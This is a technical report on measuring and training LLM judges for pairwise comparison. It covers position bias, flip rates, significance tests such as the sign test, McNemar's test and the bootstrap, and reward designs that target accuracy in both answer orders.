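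In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 29 comparisons 50 times each with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same judge's majority verdict on that question. A minority of questions produced most of these differences. On the median question, the rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. The flip rate between two runs is higher than the rate of departure from the majority. If 14% of the verdicts on a question go against the majority, two randomly chosen runs disagree about 24% of the time.

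Yagubyan describes the repeats as identical but randomized the answer order between them, so the 13.6% may include position effects. At temperature 0, the figure fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This suggests random sampling caused most of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and a little under half in GPT-4.1-mini's. Yagubyan attributes the rest to small numerical differences in how the service runs the model, but the changing order could also explain it.

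The study's evidence of position bias is also ambiguous. Response A won the majority on 72% of questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The paper describes A both as the answer shown first and as the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. With a random order, these descriptions are not equivalent, so the 72% could instead mean that the judge preferred its own writing.

Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner control in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*. Claude Opus 4.6 judged, at temperature 0, whether the two biological hypotheses in each of 180 pairs described the same mechanism. Repeating the same order changed no decisions, while reversing it changed five (3%). Order therefore seems to have caused those five changes, though the number is small. The task also differs from picking the better answer, because a verdict of "same" or "different" cannot favour whichever item came first.

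A judge can therefore give the same verdict every time a prompt is repeated, yet change it when the answers are swapped, without preferring either position. On a close pair, any change to the prompt may change the verdict, including swapping the answers. Byun and colleagues ran another test on a set of edited hypotheses, in which reversing the order changed seven decisions under each of three prompts, but mostly on different pairs. Yagubyan found that rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

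The direction of the flips helps identify a position preference, even without repeats. Random variation alone should put about as many pairs in P1 as in P2, because a judge with no position bias is equally likely to err in either order. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4.1 mini's split was 83 to 16, which chance would almost never produce, while GPT-OSS 120B's split of 36 to 48 shows little sign of an overall preference.

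### Separating sensitivity from position preference

A logistic model gives skill and position preference a number each. It uses the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The chance of a correct choice is

σ(γ + β) when the correct answer comes first, and
σ(γ − β) when the correct answer comes second.

Here γ is the judge's sensitivity, or how strongly its choice depends on which answer is correct, and β is its preference for the first position. A negative β means it prefers the second. If γ is zero, the judge's choice does not depend on which answer is correct.

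The table compares two judges with the same sensitivity, γ = 1, under the assumptions that all pairs are equally hard and that runs are independent.

| Measure | β = 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-position accuracy | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Second-position accuracy | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Averaged accuracy | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| Consistent accuracy | 53.4% | 25.6% |
| Flip rate | 39.3% | 70.9% |
| Changes on same-order repeats | 39.3% | 24.2% |
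| Correct share of consistent verdicts | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Position preference alone cuts consistent accuracy by more than half, to about the level of a judge that guesses at random. It also makes the judge appear more consistent when the same pair is repeated in the same order.

The log-odds function, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the inverse of σ, so we can recover γ and β by applying it to each single-position accuracy p. For the biased judge, the log-odds are 3 when the correct answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Their mean is γ = 1, and half their difference is β = 2. We need both orders because a first-position accuracy of 95.3% by itself would also fit an unbiased judge with γ = 3.

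*BayesJudge* derives the same separation for judges that can declare ties. In its model, the chance of a tie cancels out of the odds of one answer against the other, so the calculation can ignore ties. Its formulas divide by four instead of two because they scale γ and β differently. A judge usually returns a letter, not a probability, so estimating either quantity takes many swapped pairs.

The last row of the table is the same for both judges because position preference cancels out of the ratio R/W, which equals e^(2γ). This fits Llama-3.1-8B's results on MT-Bench, where step-by-step reasoning reduced its flips but barely changed the share in that row. Similarly, P1/P2 equals e^(2β), regardless of the judge's sensitivity.

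The example also shows why majority voting can lower consistent accuracy. Suppose each judge's verdict in each order is the majority of 11 independent runs. The unbiased judge's consistent accuracy rises from 53% to 91%, because its random errors mostly cancel. The biased judge's consistent accuracy falls from 26% to 5%. When the correct answer comes second, this judge is wrong in 73% of runs, so its majority verdict is nearly always wrong.

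Psychologists make the same separation with signal detection theory. Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, describe its basic case, in which a participant reports whether a faint stimulus appeared. Sensitivity is the ability to tell its presence from its absence. The criterion is how much evidence the participant needs before answering yes. A low criterion produces many hits, but also many false alarms. Sensitivity is

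d = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve.

For a pairwise judge, "the first answer is better" counts as a "yes". The hit rate is then first-position accuracy, and the false-alarm rate is one minus second-position accuracy. With log-odds in place of Φ⁻¹, the formula gives exactly 2γ. The unbiased and biased judges in the table have equal sensitivity on the logistic curve, but on the normal curve d is 1.23 for the unbiased judge and 1.05 for the biased one.

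Sridharan and colleagues study tasks that also include catch trials, in which no stimulus appears, so any report of one must be a guess. The closest equivalent for a judge is a pair of equally good answers. If the judge repeatedly prefers the answer in one position, a difference in quality cannot be the reason.

### When bias looks like a lack of skill

*OSCAR* applies a similar logistic model to verdicts on answers from many language models. Its sensitivity parameter, γ, measures how strongly a judge responds to the estimated difference in quality between two language models, rather than to a correctness label. Its measure of position preference, D, is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. The paper proves that leaving position out of the logistic model shrinks the estimate of γ. When the answers are close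 in quality, the estimate is about 1 − D² times the true value. For example, a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so the estimate is about 36% of the true γ.

Averaging the two orders does not fix this. The logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. When the answers are equally good, this judge picks a given answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second. The curve is fairly flat at both points, so a small improvement in the answer hardly changes the verdicts in either order, and their average changes just as little. The same effect appears for the biased judge in the table above, whose averaged accuracy of 61.1% has log-odds of 0.45, less than half its true sensitivity of 1.

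*OSCAR* checked the prediction on real verdicts. It estimated judges' position preferences on one set of questions, then their sensitivities on another, with and without a position term. Three of the 18 judges gave unusable estimates. Including the position term raised estimated sensitivity for 14 of the other 15, clearly so for six. The estimate rose from 0.356 to 0.672 for Llama-4-Scout, which favours the second answer, and from 0.289 to 0.610 for gemma-3n-E4B, which favours the first.

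The sizes of these changes had a correlation of 0.99 with those predicted by the 1 − D² formula. This mainly confirms the algebra, since it compares two versions of the same model. Better evidence for including position is that it reduced prediction error (log loss) on unseen verdicts by 14% to 23% across four datasets. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which agrees with human votes.

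*OSCAR* introduces the problem with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a judge that picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on matched swaps. A statistical model without a position term ranked it 17th of 18 judges for sensitivity, with an estimate of 0.101. Adding a position term lowered that estimate to zero. The judge's true sensitivity remains unknown, because verdicts that almost never vary contain very little information about how a judge responds to quality.

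The effect of correcting for position can depend on the dataset. On UltraFeedback, a set of general user prompts, Mixtral-8x7B's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.014 to 0.604 when the statistical model included position, moving it from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. A rule that dropped the three least sensitive judges would have excluded Mixtral before the correction but kept it afterward. On the dataset where DeepSeek's estimate fell to zero, Mixtral's also fell to zero.

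*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also gives each judge its own position term, β, and shows that a ranking model can sometimes estimate it even if every pair appears in only one order. Suppose a judge compares model X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and always sees the first-named model's answer first. Adding the log-odds of picking the first answer in each comparison cancels the three models' quality scores and leaves 3β. This requires each model to have one fixed quality score, so it works for ranking systems but not for separate question-and-answer pairs with no shared scores. Showing each pair in both orders avoids that requirement.

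The team collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. For one test, it showed five order-sensitive judges nearly all pairs in a single order, with only 5% swapped. A method that pooled the verdicts without a position term became much worse at predicting human preferences, and worse again when the team added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone. The versions with a position term stayed stable. This is good evidence that the correction improves rankings, but the test didn't check whether individual verdicts were right.

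### Where the estimates fail

The simple calculation from two accuracies assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If they were, and the runs were independent, consistent accuracy would equal first-position accuracy times second-position accuracy. For o1 on ContextualJudgeBench, that product is 57.4% × 66.2%, or 38%, but its consistent accuracy was 55.3%. Its correct verdicts in the two orders were mostly on the same pairs, so one value of γ cannot describe every pair.

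Differences between pairs distort the estimates of both γ and β. Suppose the judge's sensitivity, γ, is 3 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest. If the judge has no position preference, the calculation gives an overall γ of 0.98. If β is 2, it gives an overall γ of 1.20, even though the judge's sensitivity on each pair is the same, and it underestimates β as 1.50.

A better estimate of β is half the natural logarithm of P1/P2, because that ratio equals e^(2β) on every pair, however hard the pair is. *OSCAR* estimates position preference from matched swaps on the same principle. For GPT-4.1 mini on JudgeBench, the two accuracies give a β of 0.44, while the 83 to 16 split gives 0.82. There is no equally simple formula for a typical γ when γ varies between pairs.

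Even the ratio assumes that the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent and that β is the same across all pairs. If a judge favors the first answer on some kinds of question and the second on others, its estimated β could be zero. At temperature 0, a judge's repeated runs are nearly identical, so counting them as new evidence would make the estimates look more precise than they are.

Accuracies near 0% or 100% make γ very unstable. A judge that is right on 199 of 200 pairs when the correct answer comes first, and on 3 of 200 when it comes second, has an estimated γ of 0.55. One more error in the first order would reduce that to 0.21, and no errors in that order would make the log-odds infinite. *OSCAR* uses a statistical correction that keeps its position estimates finite in such cases, but no correction can supply the missing information.

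A high γ also doesn't improve the verdicts that a user receives. In random order, the biased judge in the example is right 61% of the time, not 73%. If it returns only letters, knowing β shows which verdicts deserve more trust, but not which are wrong. This judge is right 57% of the time when it picks the first answer and 85% of the time when it picks the second, against its bias.

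## Testing a score against chance and comparing two judges

The pairs in a benchmark are a sample, and a judge would score somewhat differently on another sample of the same kind. These chance differences can make a judge look better than guessing, or better than another judge. Counting verdicts instead of pairs, or testing every score against 25%, can make weak evidence look strong.

### Counting pairs, not verdicts

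The pair is the unit of analysis, so *What Proves You Wrong* treats its 2,400 verdicts on 1,200 pairs as 1,200 observations. Consistent accuracy gives each pair a single pass or fail, so its standard error, the typical size of the chance difference between samples, is

√(C(1 − C)/n),

where C is the score and n is the number of pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a consistent accuracy of 40%:

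| Pairs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30.4% to 49.6% |
| 350 (as in JudgeBench) | 2.6 points | 34.9% to 45.1% |
| 2,000 (as in ContextualJudgeBench) | 1.1 points | 37.9% to 42.1% |

Averaged accuracy needs a different formula, because a flipped pair earns half a point:

½ √((R + W − (R − W)²)/n).

The harm from double counting depends on how often the judge flips. If a judge never flips, its second verdict adds no information, and counting both makes the standard error of averaged accuracy look 29% smaller than it is. If it flips on about half the pairs, as a judge guessing at random would, the two methods give roughly the same standard error. Most current judges flip much less often than that, so double counting usually overstates the precision.

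With few pairs, the simple interval can include impossible values. Somani compared a computed measure of how unusual a proof's route is with the majority view of three mathematicians, and the two agreed on 11 of 12 hand-picked pairs. The simple formula gives an interval of 76% to 107%. Somani used the Wilson interval, which cannot exceed 100% and here runs from 64.6% to 98.5%. These pairs were presented more than once, but Somani counted each one once. Counting every presentation would have raised the measure's overall agreement from 53 of 76 (70%) to about 75 of 100.

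### How the 25% baseline misleads

Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 40 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 25, and flips on 35. If the true score were 25%, the standard error would be √(0.25 × 0.75/100), or 4.3 points. The score of 40% is 15 points higher, so z, the distance in standard errors, is about 3.5. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would score at least 15 points above or below 25% about once in 2,000 tries.

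But this judge is more consistent than a coin-tosser, and a judge with no knowledge would be right in both orders as often as it was wrong in both. The sign test therefore excludes the 35 flips and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the other 65 pairs at least as unevenly as the judge's 40 right and 25 wrong. This probability, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.08, which is weak evidence of skill and misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

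The judge's own baseline, half its consistency, is 32.5%. Treating this as a fixed number, as 25% is, gives a z of 1.6 instead of the correct 1.9, because the baseline and the score come from the same pairs.

The counts in *JEV-as-a-Judge* show the same problem with real judges on JudgeBench. PairRM is a small model trained to rank two answers, and the two Laya models are open-weight judges that return probabilities instead of text. All the counted outputs were valid.

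| Judge | R | W | Flipped | z against 25% | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 183 | 68 | 99 | 11.8 | below 0.001 |
| PairRM | 167 | 137 | 46 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Laya Typed | 43 | 45 | 262 | −5.5 | 0.92 |
| Laya English | 32 | 39 | 279 | −6.9 | 0.48 |

PairRM's score of 47.7% could be luck. It rarely changes its choice when the order is swapped, so it would be right in both orders on about 43% of pairs even if its choices were unrelated to the correct answers. Comparing its score with 25% instead makes it look almost as convincing as GPT-4.1 mini. The Laya models score far below 25% because they often change their choice when the order is swapped. They show no sign of preferring wrong answers, since they are right in both orders about as often as they are wrong in both.

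The strength of the evidence depends on both the lead and the number of pairs left after the flips are removed. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems try to recover a paper's idea from its bibliography, uses the same test to compare a multi-agent system with single models. On machine-learning papers, the multi-agent system had 50 wins and 35 losses, excluding ties. This lead of 15 matches the example above, but the p-value is 0.13 because there are 85 decisive cases instead of 65.

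### Why this is also a test of averaged accuracy

Averaged accuracy is R plus half the flip rate. If every output is a usable A or B, the flip rate is 1 − R − W, so averaged accuracy equals 50% + (R − W)/2, or 57.5% in the example. Testing whether R and W differ is therefore the same as testing whether averaged accuracy differs from 50%.

It may seem risky to discard the flips, since their number also varies by chance. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, prove that the sign test remains valid. They use it to decide whether a modified AI system beats its predecessor on pass/fail tasks, but the argument carries over directly:

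1. Score each pair +1 if the judge is right in both orders, −1 if it is wrong in both, and 0 if it flips. The expected score is R − W, using the judge's true rates.
2. Suppose M pairs have non-zero scores. If the pairs are independent, the number of +1s among them follows a binomial distribution with success probability R/(R + W).
3. That probability is at most 1/2 exactly when R − W is zero or less.

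A fair coin is therefore the right comparison for any number of flips and any sample size. Sun and colleagues test only for improvement, whereas this report uses a two-sided p-value, calculated by doubling the smaller tail probability.

The equivalence may not hold when there are ties or unusable outputs. For example, if unusable outputs count as wrong, averaged accuracy can fall below 50% even when R is greater than W. One solution is to give half credit for ties and unusable outputs, then test whether the mean score per pair differs from one half. Under a rule like JudgeBench's, which passes a pair with one correct verdict and one tie, the sign test should compare the number of pairs that pass with the number that would pass if the labels were reversed.

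### How many pairs a test needs

Consistent accuracy is a less efficient score to test than averaged accuracy, even when a judge's runs are independent and 25% is therefore the right baseline. A judge that is right 55% of the time on each run has an expected consistent accuracy of 0.55², or 30.25%, which is 5.25 points above 25%. Its expected averaged accuracy is 55%, which is 5 points above 50%.

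The number of pairs needed is proportional to the variance per pair divided by the square of the gap. Under pure guessing, the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875 for consistent accuracy. For averaged accuracy, it is half the variance of one coin toss, or 0.125. This gives

consistent accuracy: 0.1875 / 0.0525² = 68.0
averaged accuracy: 0.125 / 0.05² = 50.0

and 68.0/50.0 = 1.36, so testing consistent accuracy takes about 36% more pairs.

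For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, both figures must be multiplied by (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. This gives about 534 pairs for consistent accuracy and 392 for averaged accuracy. Miller's sample-size formula has the same form. The variance of consistent accuracy is slightly higher at 30.25% than at 25%, which raises its requirement to about 554 pairs, 41% more than for averaged accuracy. The sign test needs about 395 pairs.

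The more consistent a judge is, the more pairs it takes to distinguish the same averaged accuracy from chance, because the second verdict more often repeats the first. The judge in this calculation is consistent on 50.5% of pairs. A judge that also averages 55% but is consistent on 90% would need about 700 pairs. For a judge consistent on 80% of pairs, a benchmark of 350 pairs can reliably distinguish an averaged accuracy of about 57% or more from chance. With 100 pairs, the judge would need to reach about 63%.

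### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

In the JudgeBench results from *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV is right in both orders on 259 pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 239. Whether JEV's 20-pair lead could be luck depends on how many pairs only one of the two judges got right in both orders.

McNemar's test counts the pairs that only the first judge passed and those that only the second passed, then applies the sign test to the two counts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this exact form. If JEV alone passed 40 pairs and Gemini alone passed 20, p would be about 0.01. If the counts were 70 and 50, JEV would still lead by 20 pairs, but p would be about 0.08. The published totals fit either case, so telling them apart requires the results for individual pairs.

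In Somani's paper, a language model agreed with the mathematicians on 60 of 76 pairs, and the computed measure agreed on 53. The model alone was right on 15 pairs and the measure alone on 8. For these counts, the test gives a p-value of 0.21.

*Judging the Judges* estimates that a study of its size, with 400 pairs, can reach 80% power if the two methods differ on roughly 40 to 50 of them. This assumes that those pairs split fairly unevenly between the methods. With 45 such pairs, one method would have to win about 70% of them on average.

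McNemar's test gives a p-value but not the size of the difference. A bootstrap gives an interval for it:

1. Draw n pairs at random from the n in the benchmark, with replacement. Keep both orders and both judges' results together for each pair.
2. Compute each judge's score on the drawn pairs and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

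The same procedure works for averaged accuracy, where a pair can earn half a point and McNemar's test doesn't apply.

Keeping the judges' results together usually narrows the interval, because judges tend to find the same pairs hard. *JEV-as-a-Judge* puts GPT-6 Astra's single-order lead over JEV on JudgeBench at 14.6 points, with an interval of 10.3 to 18.9. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give about 9.5 to 19.6. Miller gives a formula for the paired standard error:

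√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B),

where ρ is the correlation between the judges' scores on individual pairs. For JEV's lead of 5.7 points over Gemini 3 Flash, this is 3.4 points if ρ is 0 and 2.4 if ρ is 0.5. The lead would be significant only if ρ were above about 0.27.

Both judges' accuracies must also be computed over the same pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* leaves out abstentions and failed calls, so it compares two judges only on pairs that both scored. Excluding pairs in this way can change the result a great deal. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Qwen3.6 27B is right in both orders on 63.1% of all JudgeBench pairs, but on 84.0% of those with two valid outputs. It trails Claude Sonnet 5 by about 20 points on the first figure and is almost level with it on the second. The first figure measures how the service performed, while the second is closer to the judge's ability, unless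 the calls failed mostly on hard pairs.

Testing many judges produces some significant differences by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold. Chandrahas (2026) applied this correction in *evalci*, a software library for these tests, to nine language models' scores on 14,042 exam questions. Three of the eight differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The analysis had only total scores, and a paired analysis, which compares models question by question, might have separated more of them. Another option is to test first whether any of the judges differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a repeated-measures analysis of variance for this purpose, which reduces to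 the paired comparison when there are only two judges.

### When pairs share a question

The calculations so far assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs built from the same question are not, because one error about the question may lead a judge to get all of them wrong. Resampling whole questions in the bootstrap, with all their pairs kept together, accounts for this dependence.

*What Proves You Wrong* has 200 sets of source papers, each with four research proposals compared in all six possible pairs. Resampling whole sets widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the four models did not change in any of 10,000 resamples. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, where accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading-comprehension test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

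Miller also gives a formula that needs no resampling:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on pair i and s̄ is the mean score. The sum covers every ordered combination of two different pairs from the same question. A comparison of two judges uses the difference between their scores on each pair in place of the score.

Paraphrases and repeated runs of one question need the same treatment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, the confidence interval should be twice as wide.

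The ordinary sign test also fails when pairs share questions, but it works on one result per question. Kassis tested whether giving a model a written profile of an expert affected the quality of its advice. The main judge preferred the profile-based answer in 23% of comparisons. But each answer written without a profile appeared in comparisons for four experts, so Kassis reduced the data to one result for each of the six tasks. This gave a p-value of 0.22, so Kassis dropped the claim that profiles make advice worse. With six tasks, even a unanimous result gives a two-sided p of 0.03, so a benchmark with many pairs but few questions cannot provide strong evidence.

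### What to report

A reader can recompute every measure and test for a single judge from the four outcome counts and the report's rules for handling ties and unusable outputs. Comparing judges requires a file that lists each pair's results with a label for its source question.

Decoding settings affect how many flips are due to random variation. The judge in *What Proves You Wrong* ran at temperature 1.0, so some of its 250 order-sensitive pairs may reflect randomness rather than order. Repeating the judgments in the same order could check this. Checking that the answers were actually swapped also matters, because if they weren't, a judge that picks the same answer twice can appear to have flipped. An audit of that benchmark found 65 reverse-order prompts in which the answers had not been swapped, and the team reran them.

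A minimal report for the 100-pair example could look like this, with the split between P1 and P2 and the settings made up for illustration:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 100 pairs from 100 questions, each judged in both orders |
| Outcome counts | R 40, W 25, P1 24, P2 11 |
| Ties and unusable outputs | 0 ties and 0 unusable outputs in 200 runs |
| Tie rule | Prompt forbids ties; any tie or unusable output fails the pair |
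| Judge and decoding settings | Model version, full prompt, temperature 0, one run per order, retries only for failed connections |
| Consistent accuracy | 40% (95% Wilson interval 30.9% to 49.8%) |
| Baseline | 32.5%, half of consistency |
| Test against chance | 40 against 25, two-sided sign test, p = 0.08 |
| Averaged accuracy | 57.5% (95% interval 49.7% to 65.3%) |

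## What training for correctness in both orders changes

Developers can train a judge with the same rule used to score it, rewarding it only when it picks the correct answer in both orders. Judges trained this way flip less often, but they don't always get better at recognizing correct answers. Because consistent accuracy equals averaged accuracy minus half the flip rate, readers can use published results to work out how much of a gain came from fewer flips and how much from higher averaged accuracy.

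### How J1 turns the score into a reward

J1, the method of Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The team trained Llama models on 22,000 pairs of answers made without human annotators. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reached a wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary user prompts, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, which gave a poorer answer to the original.

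The two-order reward works as follows:

1. Put both orders of a pair in the same training batch.
2. Have the model judge each order five times, reasoning before every verdict.
3. Pay 1 if the verdicts in both orders are correct, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with its group's average, and make above-average attempts more likely.

The last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm.

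A simpler version of J1 also trains on both orders but rewards each correct verdict separately. A judge that always picks the first answer gets half the maximum reward under this version and none under the two-order rule. But the two-order rule has the same chance baselines as consistent accuracy, so a judge that guesses could double its reward, from a quarter of the maximum to half, by becoming consistent without learning anything about correctness.

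### Fewer flips, about the same accuracy

These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness:

| Training | Averaged accuracy | Flip rate | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 54.4% | 44.1% | 30.2% |
| One random order per pair | 58.0% | 36.7% | 38.3% |
| Both orders, each verdict paid separately | 58.8% | 36.8% | 39.1% |
| Both orders, paid only if both are correct | 58.3% | 28.7% | 43.9% |

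Training with a separate reward for each order improved the judge's recognition of correct answers, since averaged accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Switching to the two-order reward raised consistent accuracy by 4.8 points, from 39.1% to 43.9%, while averaged accuracy fell by 0.5 points, which could be chance. The drop in flips accounts for about 4 points of the gain. Most of the rest probably came from fewer unusable verdicts, because consistent accuracy was 1.3 points below the formula's prediction before the switch and matched it afterward.

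By the same arithmetic, the share of pairs wrong in both orders rose from about 21.5% to 27.4%, and most of the pairs that stopped flipping did not become correct. Someone who acts only on verdicts that agree in both orders would have more verdicts to use with the new judge, but about 62% of them would be right instead of 65%.

Training on both orders barely changed the flip rate on this test when each verdict was rewarded separately. Some trained judges depend far more on order than the ones tested here. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B scored 75.8% on one instruction-following test and 29.6% with the order changed. If all its verdicts were usable, it flipped on at least 46% of pairs.

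On JudgeBench, J1's two-order reward raised consistent accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4%. Higher averaged accuracy accounted for 1.2 points of that 3.4-point gain. These changes are small for 350 pairs. The judge also still had a position bias. Of its 91 flipped pairs, it was right only in the first run on 24 and only in the second on 67, whereas an unbiased judge would split them about evenly. The judge trained with separate rewards had the opposite bias, with 74 right only in the first run and 33 only in the second.

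The J1-Llama-8B in the paper's main results is the version trained with separate rewards, as is the 70B judge. The team selected models by their accuracy on RewardBench in a single order, which does not measure consistency.

### PA-GRPO pays for correctness and agreement separately

In Zheng and colleagues' PA-GRPO, the model judges each pair of answers eight times in each order. A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Each verdict in one order is then matched with one from the other order, and both earn another +1 if they pick the same answer or −1 if they don't. The reward also includes small terms for length and format.

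Leaving out those small terms, a single verdict earns:

| This verdict | Matching verdict in the other order | Correctness only | J1, two-order | PA-GRPO | Agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If the verdict in one order is wrong, PA-GRPO gives no extra reward for a correct verdict in the other order, because the penalty for disagreement cancels the reward for correctness. J1's rule also gives no extra reward in this case. If PA-GRPO weighted agreement above 1, it would reward repeating the mistake more than correcting it.

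The team tried weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 on Llama-3.1-8B. As the weight increased, consistency on MT-Bench rose from 86.4% to 88.0% and then 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 77.6% and then 76.5%. The differences are small, but they fit a trade-off in which a heavier weight improves consistency and somewhat reduces accuracy.

PA-GRPO also changes the average against which it compares each attempt. Suppose a judge picks the first answer every time, so all eight attempts are right in one order and all eight are wrong in the other. Plain GRPO averages within each order, where all the attempts score the same, so the pair gives no training signal. PA-GRPO averages over all sixteen. The right attempts earn 0 (+1 for correctness, −1 for disagreeing) and the wrong ones earn −2. The average is −1, so training reinforces the right attempts and discourages the wrong ones.

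The team trained on pairs where Llama-3.1-8B had changed its answer with the order, then compared PA-GRPO with plain GRPO. On JudgeBench, the two Qwen3 models gave opposite results:

| Judge and training | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 50.4% | 62.6% | 34.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, PA-GRPO | 60.1% | 70.0% | 45.3% | 24.7% |
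| Qwen3-32B, GRPO | 61.4% | 74.2% | 45.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, PA-GRPO | 59.4% | 75.2% | 43.4% | 31.8% |

For Qwen3-8B, consistent accuracy rose by 10.5 points. Half of the gain in consistency accounts for 3.7 of those points, and better recognition of correct answers accounts for the other 6.8. The reported accuracy gain is 9.7 points rather than 6.8, perhaps because some of the GRPO judge's verdicts were unusable and counted as wrong. With either figure, training did more than make this judge more consistent, since the judge was also wrong in both orders less often.

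Its results are weaker on other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and consistency by 3.9. On RewardBench, consistency rose by 2.2 points, but accuracy fell by 2.4.

On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B became slightly more consistent but slightly less accurate, and it was wrong in both orders more often. Its consistent accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which is only about six pairs in 350 and could be chance. The same model improved on all three measures on the other three judging benchmarks. The published table shows a larger accuracy loss on JudgeBench, 2.8 points, because it compares PA-GRPO with the best competing method there rather than with plain GRPO.

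### Why a shared average may not be enough

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, had already tried training a judge by comparing its attempts across both orders, and found that this alone did not help. Their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 49.1% on JudgeBench both before and after the training.

The paper explains the failure with an example of a judge that does well on a pair in one order and badly in the other. Training should reinforce the judge's best attempts in the hard order, but they look ordinary next to the many good attempts in the easy order. The shared average gives them a weight of about 0.3, compared with 1.0 for typical attempts in the easy order. The paper's method, EIS-GRPO, adds a second comparison within each order, which raises the weight of the best hard-order attempts to about 2.0.

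Zheng and colleagues did get a small benefit from the shared average alone, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench accuracy from 75.7% to 76.6% and its consistency from 80.6% to 84.2%. The agreement reward alone raised consistency to 83.1% but lowered accuracy to 75.2%. The two studies used different models, rewards and training pairs, so they don't show whether the second comparison is always necessary.

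EIS-GRPO itself raised consistent accuracy substantially, mostly by making the judge more consistent. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose by 7.7 points, and averaged accuracy contributed about 1.6 of those, assuming usable verdicts. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the team's own set of 1,483 harder pairs, it rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, with about 1.4 points from averaged accuracy. The share of pairs judged wrong in both orders also rose on that set, from 30.9% to 35.5%. Of the pairs on which the judge stopped flipping, roughly three in five ended up right in both orders and two in five wrong in both.

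### What J1's pointwise judges gain

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pointwise judges to score answers from 0 to 10. The training pairs were the same, and the reward was 1 if the correct answer got the higher score. The team concludes that pointwise judges do better by the stricter measure, consistent accuracy. The comparison looks different when a tied score earns half a point, as it would if the user broke ties at random:

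| Judge and test set | Consistent accuracy, pairwise | Consistent accuracy, pointwise | Averaged accuracy, pairwise | Accuracy with half credit for ties, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 39.1% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.7% | 68.3% |

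The pairwise judges here are the ones trained with separate rewards. On PPE Correctness, the 8B pointwise judge's lead of 14.7 points disappears. The pointwise judge ties on 9.4% of pairs, while the pairwise judge flips on 36.8%. Consistent accuracy gives no credit for ties or flips. On JudgeBench, the pointwise judge keeps a lead at 8B but trails at 70B.

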